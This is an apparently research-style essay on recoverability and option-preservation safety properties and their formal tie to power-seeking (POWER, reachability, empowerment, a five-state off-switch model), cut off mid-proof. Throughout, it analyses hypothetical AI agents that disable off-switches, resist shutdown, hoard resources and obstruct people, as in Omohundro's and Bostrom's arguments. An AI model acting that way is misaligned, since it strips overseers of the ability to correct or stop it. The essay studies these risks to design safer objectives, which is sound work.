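# Preserving options and seeking power in reversibility-based safety properties

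## Recoverability, options and the worry about power

A reversibility-based safety property requires that an AI system never put the world in a state it cannot recover from. The narrower kind, a recoverability property, specifies which states must remain reachable, such as the system's starting state or a region that people regard as safe. Option preservation is broader and requires that many future states or goals remain attainable, whichever of them people turn out to want.

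The idea appeals to designers because people make mistakes when they tell a machine what to do, and a mistake matters less if they can go back and fix it. But the main formal models measure an agent's power by what the agent can still reach or achieve, so an instruction to keep options open can look a lot like an instruction to keep power. Researchers working on safe exploration, side effects and shutdown have been asking since about 2012 whether that resemblance is real and whether a careful formulation can avoid it.

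### States, actions and what an agent can still reach

Nearly all of this work uses a model called the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the *states* the world can be in. For a household robot handling a drinking glass, these could be the glass on the table, in the robot's gripper, on the shelf, or in pieces on the floor. The MDP also specifies the *actions* open to the robot, such as lifting the glass, shelving it or waiting, and the probability of each next state for each state and action. For example, lifting might work nine times in ten, with the glass slipping and breaking the other time. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

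A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and designers use it to express a goal. Here the robot gets 1 for every step on which the glass stands on the shelf, and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 0.9 and a reward two steps away counts 0.81. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards, and its *optimal value* is the highest value any policy can achieve there. Once the glass is on the shelf, the optimal value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. While the glass is still on the table, it is 7.29, because the shelf is two steps away and the robot has a nine in ten chance of getting there. Optimal value is also called attainable utility. It measures how well an agent could do on a given goal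 if it pursued that goal from now on.

The broken glass is a *terminal state*, meaning that every action taken there leads straight back to it. Terminal states are also called absorbing. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that if there is even one, not every state can be reached from every other. The safety literature calls the bad ones "fatal states".

Reachability puts a number on this. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

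$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. If the policy never arrives, the number of steps is infinite and the term is zero. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.9, the shelf has reachability 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 from the table and 0 from the floor. With $\gamma_r$ = 1, time stops mattering and the formula gives the probability of ever arriving under the best policy, which is 0.9 from the table. So the undiscounted version responds only to what is gone for good, while the discounted version also marks down a detour that the robot could easily reverse.

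The reachability of a state $y$ is the optimal value for an agent whose only goal is to get to $y$. What an agent can still reach and how well it could do at various goals are therefore more closely related than they seem, and most of the problems with option preservation come from this connection.

### Recoverability as a checkable property

Whether an agent can undo a change depends on its capabilities. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) illustrates this with a dropped glass and only some glue to mend it. It argues that classical physics is fundamentally reversible, though reversing a change sometimes takes a great deal of work, so "irreversible" has to mean irreversible within the agent's capability. An agent with better tools can therefore take more drastic actions and still satisfy the same recoverability property, because it could undo them.

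The same work defines a recoverable MDP by reward instead of by states: the best long-run average reward must be equal from every starting state. If the kitchen holds a second, identical glass, breaking the first doesn't lower that average, so the MDP can count as recoverable even though one state can never be reached again. Most safety proposals are stricter and are based on whether the states themselves can be recovered.

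Learning algorithms for unknown environments have often relied on ergodicity, the assumption that a suitable policy can eventually get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) argues that this assumption fails in the real world, because most physical systems would break before a learner had explored much. It therefore restricts the learner to policies that guarantee ergodicity. Imposing this restriction exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on large problems. The paper instead uses an efficient algorithm that keeps the guarantee but may miss the best way to explore, and tests it on several problems, including a simulated exploration of Martian terrain.

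One common rule requires the agent to keep its starting state reachable. Another, from control engineering, requires it to keep a safe region reachable. Applied as hard constraints, such rules can forbid the task itself. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to make an omelette, but the starting-state rule forbids it to break the eggs. The safe-region rule avoids this problem if the region includes states in which the eggs are broken.

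Engineers who verify software and hardware have a standard notation for the starting-state rule. Tripakis (2019), in the university lecture slides *Formal Specification*, writes it in computation tree logic as AG EF *init*. AG means "at every point on every path", and EF means "some path from here eventually gets to". The formula therefore requires that the system can return to its initial state from any state it can reach.

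The property requires only that recovery remain possible, so a system can satisfy it without ever recovering. Tripakis illustrates a close relative, "it is possible to recover from any fault", with a system that has one normal state, one faulty state, and a recovery step from the faulty state to the normal one. The system satisfies the property even though one possible run stays in the faulty state forever. An observer therefore cannot tell from a single run whether the property holds, and linear temporal logic, which describes runs one at a time, has no equivalent formula.

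A property like this would fit naturally into the guaranteed-safe AI research programme, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes as combining three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, including what the modellers are unsure of. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For the robot, the world model would be the MDP above. The specification might require that, from every state the robot could bring about, some policy get back to an unbroken glass with probability at least 0.99. The verifier would reject any robot that lifts the glass with its present gripper, since one lift in ten drops the glass on the floor. The result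 would be different with a softer floor or a better gripper.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

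Two features of the framework make recoverability look like a good candidate for the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context). Hand-written rules for limited properties sit at level 3. A recoverability property for a small system belongs at about that level, because whoever writes it has to say which states are safe but not which of them is best. The programme also excludes unbounded evaluations of the world, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimising. A threshold such as "at least 0.99" meets this requirement. "Keep as many options open as possible" is a worse fit, because in an open-ended world there may always be one more option to secure.

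### Why designers want the world to stay recoverable

The case for recoverability rests on the likelihood that the goal is wrong. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat the design of a goal as a game in rounds. Designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers see what went wrong and correct the function, and the agent optimises the new one. The aim is for the agent to do well by the *correct* reward function over the whole game. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place in an early round does little harm. If it breaks expensive equipment, correcting the reward function straight afterwards doesn't help, because the equipment is still broken.

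Nobody in this game knows the correct goal in advance, so nobody can tell the agent to protect what that goal needs. Turner and colleagues propose protecting the ability to pursue many goals. Spilled paint obstructs every goal that needs a clean floor, and damage to a versatile machine obstructs production of everything it could have made. Because goals overlap in what they need, an agent that keeps many of them attainable will often keep the correct one attainable too. This step from recoverability to option preservation is reasonable when the designers don't know what they will want later.

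*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal square. The agent must be steered away from the short route, which pushes the box down into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, from where the agent can move it back. The agent's reward is for reaching the goal and does not depend on the box. A separate score, hidden from the agent, deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

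The same concern now applies to software agents that edit files and send messages. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts each action an agent proposes into one of five reversibility classes, R0 to R4, before it runs. The default configuration asks before allowing actions in the three highest classes. The paper's examples show why undoing an action may not be enough. Readers may still remember a deleted public message, and restoring an old copy of a file can wipe out a colleague's later work. An action that someone can compensate for may still do serious harm before they do so. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) define AI safety by irreversibility, but they propose denying AI systems the authority to make irreversible decisions, which is different from making the systems responsible for keeping the world reversible.

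### The worry about power

Suppose the household robot is responsible for keeping as many states of the kitchen reachable as it can, where "reachable" means, as in the formula above, reachable by the robot's own actions. The robot can reach nothing when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. A charged battery, spare parts and the key to the cupboard all put more states within its reach, so it has a reason to acquire and keep them. When a resident picks up the glass to throw it away, the robot has a reason to get in the way, because losing the glass would make some states unreachable. All of these reasons follow from the requirement that was supposed to make the robot safe, and none depends on malice or self-concern.

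In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define "power" in a matching way, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formal measure, POWER, is the average of how well an agent could do across many possible goals. They regard power-seeking as a matter of degree, so choosing to "live and keep some options open" seeks more power than choosing to "die and keep no options open".

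The worry is older than the formal work. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in a conference volume in 2008, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Self-protection and the acquisition of resources were among them. His best-known illustration is a chess-playing robot. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own measure being off is a very poor outcome, and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to obtain space, energy and matter, since, as Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, put it, having more of these helps with almost any goal. (Sixteen years after that talk he was one of the co-authors of the guaranteed-safe AI paper.)

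Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro and restated the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and gathering resources. An agent that wants only to compute digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats to itself, which might include humans. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He also noted limits to the thesis: gathering more resources may not be worth the effort if an agent's technology makes it difficult, and rivals may already hold what the agent would need.

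Bostrom notes in a footnote that an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might, after making them, use any spare resources to count them again and again, as long as checking had no downside. A modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour if the agent maximises the probability of having met it. The same would hold for an agent that maximised its certainty that the kitchen was recoverable. An agent that needed only to reach a threshold of 0.99 could stop when it got there, so it matters a great deal whether a specification sets a threshold or requires a maximum.

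Later work has extended the argument and also qualified it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists control over one's environment, including humans, among the generally useful aims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the power-seeking literature has added "optionality", which means being in states from which more future goals remain achievable. It also cites the philosopher Gallow, who argues that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards such choices and do not guarantee them. However, one of the biases he finds is towards choices that leave more choices for later. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) has a similar reservation about survival. The argument shows that a capable system with a goal *may have a reason* to stay active, but not that every AI system will act on one.

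That reservation is weaker for an agent that must preserve its own options. In Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, options are a means to an agent's other goals, so how strongly it pursues them depends on those goals. A chess robot that could finish its games in the next ten minutes would have little reason to keep options open for the following year. If preserving options is part of the objective, the agent has a reason to keep them whatever its task is, even if it has none.

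### The off-switch world

The off-switch world is a five-state model of the conflict between keeping options and accepting shutdown. It reduces the conflict to a single decision and its consequences, and is small enough to follow by hand. Earlier gridworlds model similar situations. In one by Leike and colleagues, an agent must pass through a corridor square that halts it half the time, unless it first takes a longer route to a button that disables the interruption. In one used by Turner and colleagues, the episode ends unless the agent disables an off-switch within its first two steps.

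In START, shutdown is imminent. The agent can wait and go to OFF, which is permanent, or disable the switch and go to FREE. In FREE it can move about two rooms, A and B, which stand for whatever it might do once nobody can stop it. It can also still choose to go to OFF. Every move takes one step and always succeeds.

| State | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| START | wait → OFF; disable the switch → FREE |
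| OFF | stay in OFF |
| FREE | stay in FREE; → A; → B; → OFF |
| A | stay in A; → FREE |
| B | stay in B; → FREE |

From A or B, the agent has to pass through FREE to get to OFF or to the other room. No move leads back to START.

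## How power is measured, and when it equals a count of reachable states

In the off-switch world, a robot that waits ends up in one state for good, while a robot that disables the switch can keep choosing among four. Most people would call the second robot more powerful. Turner and colleagues measure this kind of power with a quantity they call POWER. In simple worlds, and for simple goals, POWER is exactly the share of states that the robot can still reach, so keeping as many states reachable as possible is the same as keeping as much POWER as possible.

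### The definition of POWER

The starting point is attainable utility, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for a state $s$ and a goal with reward function $R$. Turner and colleagues average it over many goals and make two corrections:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, which fixes how likely each goal is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The formula uses the best policy for each goal separately and then averages the results, so the agent never pursues a blend of all the goals.

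The first correction subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. Rewards from the next step onwards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The second correction, the factor in front, divides by that total, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards and stays on the same scale as the rewards. Without this factor, the result would grow with γ even if the agent's options stayed the same. For example, a dead end with a reward of 1/2 per step has a value of 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, but its POWER is 1/2 in both cases.

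In the paper's example, each state has a random reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At a dead end, the agent can only collect that state's reward, which averages 1/2. Suppose instead that the agent can either stay in its current state or move to a neighbour and stay there. It settles in whichever state has the higher reward. The chance that both rewards are below $x$ is $x^2$, so the higher one averages 2/3, which is the POWER of the current state.

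A third state in the paper falls between these. The agent can stay in it, but can visit the neighbour for only one step at a time. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can therefore collect it only on every other step. The state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

An agent that can go in one step to any of $k$ states and stay there has a POWER of $k/(k+1)$ under random rewards. No state's POWER can exceed the expected highest reward across all states. A state reaches this limit if the agent can go from it to every state in one step and stay in each.

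### From POWER to a count of reachable states

The link between power and reachability is easier to see with a simpler set of goals. Suppose each goal is to be in one particular state $g$, with reward 1 in $g$ and 0 everywhere else, and all $n$ goals are equally likely. Suppose also that every move succeeds and that the agent can stay in any state as long as it likes.

If $g$ is $d$ steps away, the best policy takes the shortest route there and stays. It collects γᵈ + γᵈ⁺¹ + ..., which adds up to γᵈ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front turns this into γᵈ⁻¹. If the agent is already in $g$, it stays there, and once the formula has subtracted the current reward the term comes to 1. If the agent cannot get to $g$ at all, the term is 0. Therefore

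$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g\ \text{reachable from}\ s}\gamma^{\max(d(s,g)-1,\;0)}$$

For every $g$ except the current state, the term is the discounted reachability of $g$, γᵈ, divided by γ. As γ approaches 1, the term for each reachable state approaches 1, and POWER approaches the fraction of all states that are reachable.

The table applies both sets of goals to the off-switch world.

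| State | Where the robot can go and stay | One-state goals, γ = 0.9 | One-state goals, γ → 1 | Random rewards, γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | OFF, FREE, A, B | 0.76 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| OFF | OFF | 0.20 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| FREE | OFF, FREE, A, B | 0.80 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| A or B | OFF, FREE, A, B | 0.76 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

START breaks one of the assumptions, because the robot can neither stay in it nor come back. For the goal "be in START", the robot already has the only reward it will ever get, and the formula subtracts that reward, so START adds nothing even to its own score. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, at γ = 1, POWER depends only on the states that an agent can keep visiting forever. A state that the agent can visit only on every third step counts as a third of a state.

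The two sets of goals give 4/5 for different reasons. With one-state goals, the robot can reach four states out of five, while with random rewards, the best of four draws averages 4/5. The numbers match because exactly one state is unreachable. Adding a cellar that the robot could never enter would lower the score for one-state goals to 4/6 but leave the score for random rewards unchanged.

Both measures rank the states in the same order, but shutting down, which moves the agent from START to OFF, lowers POWER by 0.6 with one-state goals and by 0.3 with random rewards. The drop is smaller with random rewards because each additional option then adds less to the expected maximum than the one before it. A designer who penalised lost POWER would therefore change the size of the penalty by choosing different goals, perhaps without noticing.

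In a deterministic world, anything an agent can reach after a move was already reachable before it, so as γ approaches 1, the agent's POWER can stay the same or fall, but never rise. A robot that fetches the cupboard key gains no POWER in this limit, since it could already have fetched the key. If outcomes are random, a lucky one can raise POWER, but no action raises it on average. In this limit, the robot that disables its switch keeps the 4/5 it had in START, and the robot that waits drops to 1/5. When γ is below 1, POWER also depends on how soon the robot can reach each state, so disabling the switch raises it slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80, because the rooms are now one step nearer.

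Reversible moves hardly affect POWER if the agent is patient. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single sure step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. FREE and A differ by 0.04 at γ = 0.9, well inside the limit of 0.1. A large drop in a single sure step must therefore come from a step that the agent cannot undo with certainty in one step. This result is the closest formal tie between power and reversibility. For a patient agent, protecting POWER largely means avoiding irreversible losses of its own options.

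When moves can fail, the count of reachable states becomes a sum of probabilities. Each goal state where the agent can stay adds the probability of reaching it under the best policy for doing so. With the glass still on the table, the household robot has at best a 0.9 chance of getting it to the shelf, so "glass on the shelf" adds 0.9 to the sum.

### A reward for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, arrived at nearly the same quantity from the opposite direction, as something to reward. Their reason is the usual one for option preservation: people may want something else from the agent later, such as putting flowers in a vase that it could break on its way across the room. So on top of the reward for its current task, the agent receives an auxiliary reward in each state:

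$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V^*_i(s),\qquad V^*_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Future task $i$ is to reach a goal state $g_i$, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to get there from $s$, so $V^*_i(s)$ is the discounted reachability of $g_i$. $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, which the paper sets to $1/n$ for every state. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one, and the experiments use the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task.

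$D(s)$ equals 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and 1 − γ if it doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues treat γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so at each step the future task begins with probability 1 − γ. As a result, an agent that stays in one state forever receives the same discounted total as one whose task ends there.

Without β and $D$, what remains is an average, over equally likely goals, of how well the agent could do on each. This differs from POWER with one-state goals in two small ways. A future task pays once, on arrival, while the goals in POWER go on paying for as long as the agent stays. The future-task formula also does not subtract anything for the current state. In a deterministic world where the agent can stay anywhere, the two are related by

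$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V^*_i(s)=\gamma\,\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)+\frac{1-\gamma}{n}$$

Since γ and $n$ are the same for every state, the future-task average and POWER rank the states in the same order. In the off-switch world with γ = 0.9, the average is 0.74 in FREE and 0.20 in OFF. START scores highest, at 0.884, because the formula counts the state the robot is already in. The robot loses that part of the score whichever way it moves.

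Krakovna and colleagues argue that such simple goals cover many cases because many complicated tasks break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both. They also show that the reward in this form gives the agent incentives to interfere, which they correct by comparing against a default course of action. The uncorrected version is effectively a reward for POWER, although it was proposed as a way to prevent damage.

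### Which goals count

The match between POWER and a count of states depends on the goals, and a designer has to choose these.

The narrowest choice is a single goal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state is the same as rewarding it for one future task, whose goal is the starting state. In the off-switch world, the robot's two moves get the same reward because START can't be reached from either FREE or OFF. Likewise, once an egg is broken for the omelette, the starting state is out of reach, so setting the kitchen on fire doesn't reduce the agent's reward any further.

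The effect of a recoverability property depends on its target state. If OFF must remain reachable, the robot may wait or disable the switch, since FREE has a move to OFF. If room A must remain reachable, the robot has to disable the switch. So a requirement to keep one state reachable can require the robot to seek power, permit shutdown or favour neither. Such requirements systematically favour power only when the agent has to preserve many states or goals.

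Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends on the probability of each goal, and that if the only possible goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has maximal POWER. In the off-switch world, unusually, FREE has at least as much POWER as OFF whatever the distribution, because a robot in FREE that wants to be off can be off one step later. If the designer removed the move from FREE to OFF, this would no longer hold for every distribution. With a probability of 9/10 on the goal "be off", OFF would have a POWER of 0.9 and FREE at most 0.1. The theorems about what holds for most goals are an attempt to draw general conclusions despite this dependence.

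Some pairs of states cannot be ranked by power until someone specifies the goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations, no notion of power that could be useful for nearly every goal ranks an agent's options. For example, if γ is below 1, an agent is better placed in whichever of rooms A and B it wants to be in. Averaging over goals always gives each room a number, but how the two numbers compare depends entirely on the distribution of goals.

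POWER also depends on what the modeller counts as one state. If the modeller distinguishes a hundred positions in each of rooms A and B, the model has 203 states. With one-state goals, the POWER of OFF then drops from 1/5 to 1/203, although nothing about the robot or the house has changed. With random rewards, the POWER of OFF stays at 1/2, but the POWER of FREE rises from 4/5 to 202/203.

The same trick can raise the POWER of shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If OFF became a Dreamland of 16 states, its POWER with one-state goals would be 16/20, the same 4/5 that FREE had in the original model. A very large Dreamland would have more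 POWER than any ordinary room that did not lead to it. Thorstad thinks that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are substantially alike and value them similarly. That seems right, but it is an objection to counting states at all, so it also applies to designers who reward an agent for the number of states it can reach.

One remedy is to make goals coarser than states. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) reject single states as goals because such a set of goals would not behave well when someone refines the world model. They instead use sets of states that represent an event. "The robot is in room A" then remains one goal however many positions the model distinguishes. Someone still has to decide which events should count as goals, so the measure is no longer a neutral fact about the structure of the world.

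### Options that the agent cannot use

POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, some policy picks the winning ticket, so any ticket buyer counts as able to win under the formula, but it would be odd to say that the buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that depends on the policies an agent knows.

In one example, an environment has five possible end states. Three are easy to reach, and the other two each require one particular action hidden among an astronomically large number of others. Under random rewards and at γ = 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy end states, and to 5/6 with full knowledge, so an agent can gain power by learning, without changing anything in the world. An agent with partial knowledge has more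 usable power if it goes to a place with two easy exits, but more POWER in the ideal sense, which assumes full knowledge, if it goes to the place with the two hidden ones.

Every number so far describes the robot's abilities, but one could choose to measure people's abilities instead. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Alex Turner that people mind a broken vase because *they* can no longer use it. Turner replied that the robot's abilities are measured largely for convenience, since its possible actions are known and a person's are hard to write down. He added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. Both conditions matter, because a robot that has disabled its switch may still be able to do the right thing, and will have high POWER, even though people can no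 longer correct it.

### Empowerment, a measure of control without goals

An older measure does without goals altogether. *Empowerment* is a term from information theory, and it stands for the amount of influence that an agent's actions have on what it will later observe. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with a corkscrew: people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. The formula is

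$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $A$ is a fixed-length sequence of actions, $S'$ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions. Empowerment therefore measures how much influence the agent could have, regardless of what it actually does.

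Salge and colleagues show that in a deterministic world with a finite number of states, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For sequences of two or more steps in the off-switch world, empowerment is 0 bits in OFF, where the agent can reach one state, and 2 bits in every other state, where it can reach four. These values equal the base-2 logarithm of five times the POWER for one-state goals in the limit. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death and conclude that maximising empowerment provides a natural drive to avoid death.

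Outside such simple worlds, the measures can differ. Empowerment needs a fixed horizon, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which it keeps changing with whether the number of steps is odd or even, however long the horizon. Empowerment also depends only on where the agent can end up. They compare two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, though only one lets the agent choose its intermediate and later states independently. That state has higher POWER.

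Power and the count of reachable states differ more when actions are unreliable. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure of a person's power that stays close to reachability. For each possible goal, it takes the discounted probability that the person attains it and raises this to an exponent. It then adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. A person who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has log₂ $k$ bits of power. They prove that this power is never less than empowerment when the exponent is 1, each outcome has one goal, and a fully rational person makes a single choice.

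Suppose a person chooses between two outcomes, and each choice succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise produces the other outcome. The goal-based measure gives log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, while empowerment gives about 0.53 bits. Empowerment is lower because an observer can't be certain from the outcome which action led to it.

An exponent above 1 favors outcomes that can be reached with certainty. With an exponent of 1, a choice between two certain outcomes and a choice between two coin tosses that cover four outcomes both score 2. POWER with one-state goals also scores these choices equally. With an exponent of 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, the certain outcomes still score 2 but the coin tosses score 1. This matters for recoverability, since a designer would presumably prefer two sure ways back to four doubtful ones.

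Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved a partial link between empowerment and the ability to pursue random goals in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. Their result assumes that rewards are random and impartial between states, and that the agent learns the goal and then picks the best of the skills that maximise its empowerment. In worlds with finitely many states, the agent's expected reward is at least about half its empowerment, measured in natural-logarithm units.

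This lower bound does not rank the states. In one of their examples, the agent can reliably reach either of two end states from one state, while from another it can aim for any of three but sometimes lands in the wrong one. Empowerment is higher in the first state, and average reward is higher in the second. If the goals favour some states over others, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and be almost useless for gaining reward.

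*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a robot that maximises a person's empowerment leaves them unable to attain any of their four possible goals. The robot can either open the routes to the goals and freeze a board of seven toggle switches, or let the person play with the board and block every route to a goal. Over three steps, the person's empowerment is about 3.7 bits if the robot opens the routes and 9 bits if it offers the board, so the robot offers the board.

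They also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, making every outcome a possible goal so that this trap could not arise. The rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with goal-based power still averaged only 0.58.

The toggle board scores lower under POWER only if the goal distribution leaves out the toggles. If each of the board's 128 configurations counts as a goal, with the same probability as each of the four things the person might want, the board scores higher under POWER as well.

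## What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the off-switch world, a robot has more POWER after disabling its switch than after waiting, but that alone gives it no reason to disable the switch, since a robot whose only goal is to be off should wait. To connect POWER with behaviour, Turner and colleagues asked how many goals make each action optimal. They proved that, if the environment has a certain kind of symmetry, the action that keeps more options open is optimal for at least as many goals as the action that closes them off.

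### A vote among goals

A reward function on five states is a list of five numbers. If the numbers are all different, there are 120 ways to hand them out to the states, and each way is a different reward function. The paper calls this collection the *orbit* of the original reward function. To compare two actions, each reward function in the orbit votes for whichever action is better under it, and abstains if the two are equally good. An inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it gets at least as many votes as its opposite. In symbols, for two quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$ that depend on the distribution of goals $\mathcal D$, the statement $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ means that for every $\mathcal D$

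$$\left|\{\mathcal D'\in \text{orbit}(\mathcal D): f_1(\mathcal D')>f_2(\mathcal D')\}\right|\ \geq\ \left|\{\mathcal D'\in \text{orbit}(\mathcal D): f_1(\mathcal D')<f_2(\mathcal D')\}\right|$$

The theorems cover particular goals as well as uncertain ones, because a single known reward function is a distribution that puts all its probability on one goal. Their definition of "most" is weaker than the everyday one, because an even split satisfies it.

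The off-switch world is small enough to count. Give its five states the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in each of the 120 possible orders, and work out the best first move from START:

| γ | Orders in which waiting is best | Orders in which disabling is best | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 90 | 0 |

For example, suppose OFF has reward 4, FREE has 1 and room A has 5. Leaving out the reward for START, which the robot gets either way, a robot with γ = 0.9 earns 36 by waiting and 41.4 by going through FREE to A, so it disables the switch. With γ = 0.5 the totals are 4 and 3, so it waits. An impatient robot cares mainly about the next state, and OFF has the higher reward as often as FREE does. A patient robot gains more from having several places to go. At every γ, the theorem guarantees which choice is optimal for more reward functions, but not how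 many more.

If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, shuffling the rewards among states leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. The result is then a comparison of probabilities under that single distribution, and disabling the switch is at least as likely to be optimal as waiting.

### The proof by swapping

Turner and colleagues illustrate the proof with an agent at a junction. If it goes left, it passes through an entrance and can then move to an upper or a lower state. It can stay in the lower state indefinitely, but from the upper one it has to go straight back to the lower. The layout on the right is the same, except that the agent can stay in either state. It can't cross from one side to the other or return to the junction. A third move from the junction leads to a terminal state, which doesn't matter for comparing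 left with right.

The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. In the off-switch world with γ = 0.9, waiting gives 1 visit to START and 9 discounted visits to OFF, while disabling the switch and staying in FREE gives 1 visit to START and 9 discounted visits to FREE. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its discounted visits to each state times the reward there. Exchanging the rewards of two states therefore changes a policy's value in the same way as exchanging its visits to them.

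Suppose some reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, and call the best left-hand policy L. We then swap the reward of each left-hand state with that of its counterpart on the right.

1. The right-hand policy that mirrors L is now worth what L was worth before.
2. Every left-hand policy has a mirror image on the right, and is now worth what that image was worth before.
3. Before the exchange, every right-hand policy was worth less than L. So every left-hand policy is now worth less than the mirror image of L, and going right is strictly better.

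The exchange turns each vote for left into a vote for right. It can't turn two different reward functions into the same one, because repeating it restores the original. Right therefore gets at least as many votes as left.

The argument does not work in the other direction, because the agent can stay in the upper right-hand state but has no matching option on the left. Suppose that state has a reward of 10, the upper left-hand state has 8, all others have 0, and γ = 0.9. Going right is better, since the agent can collect 10 on every step there but 8 only on every other step on the left. Going right is still better if the two rewards are swapped, because 8 on every step is worth more than 10 on every other step.

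The general result is Proposition 6.9 of the paper. Let $\mathcal F(s,a)$ be the set of visit counts that an agent can produce by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following any policy afterwards. This set *contains a copy* of $\mathcal F(s,a')$ if some exchange of pairs of states turns every member of $\mathcal F(s,a')$ into a member of $\mathcal F(s,a)$. If it does, then for every γ

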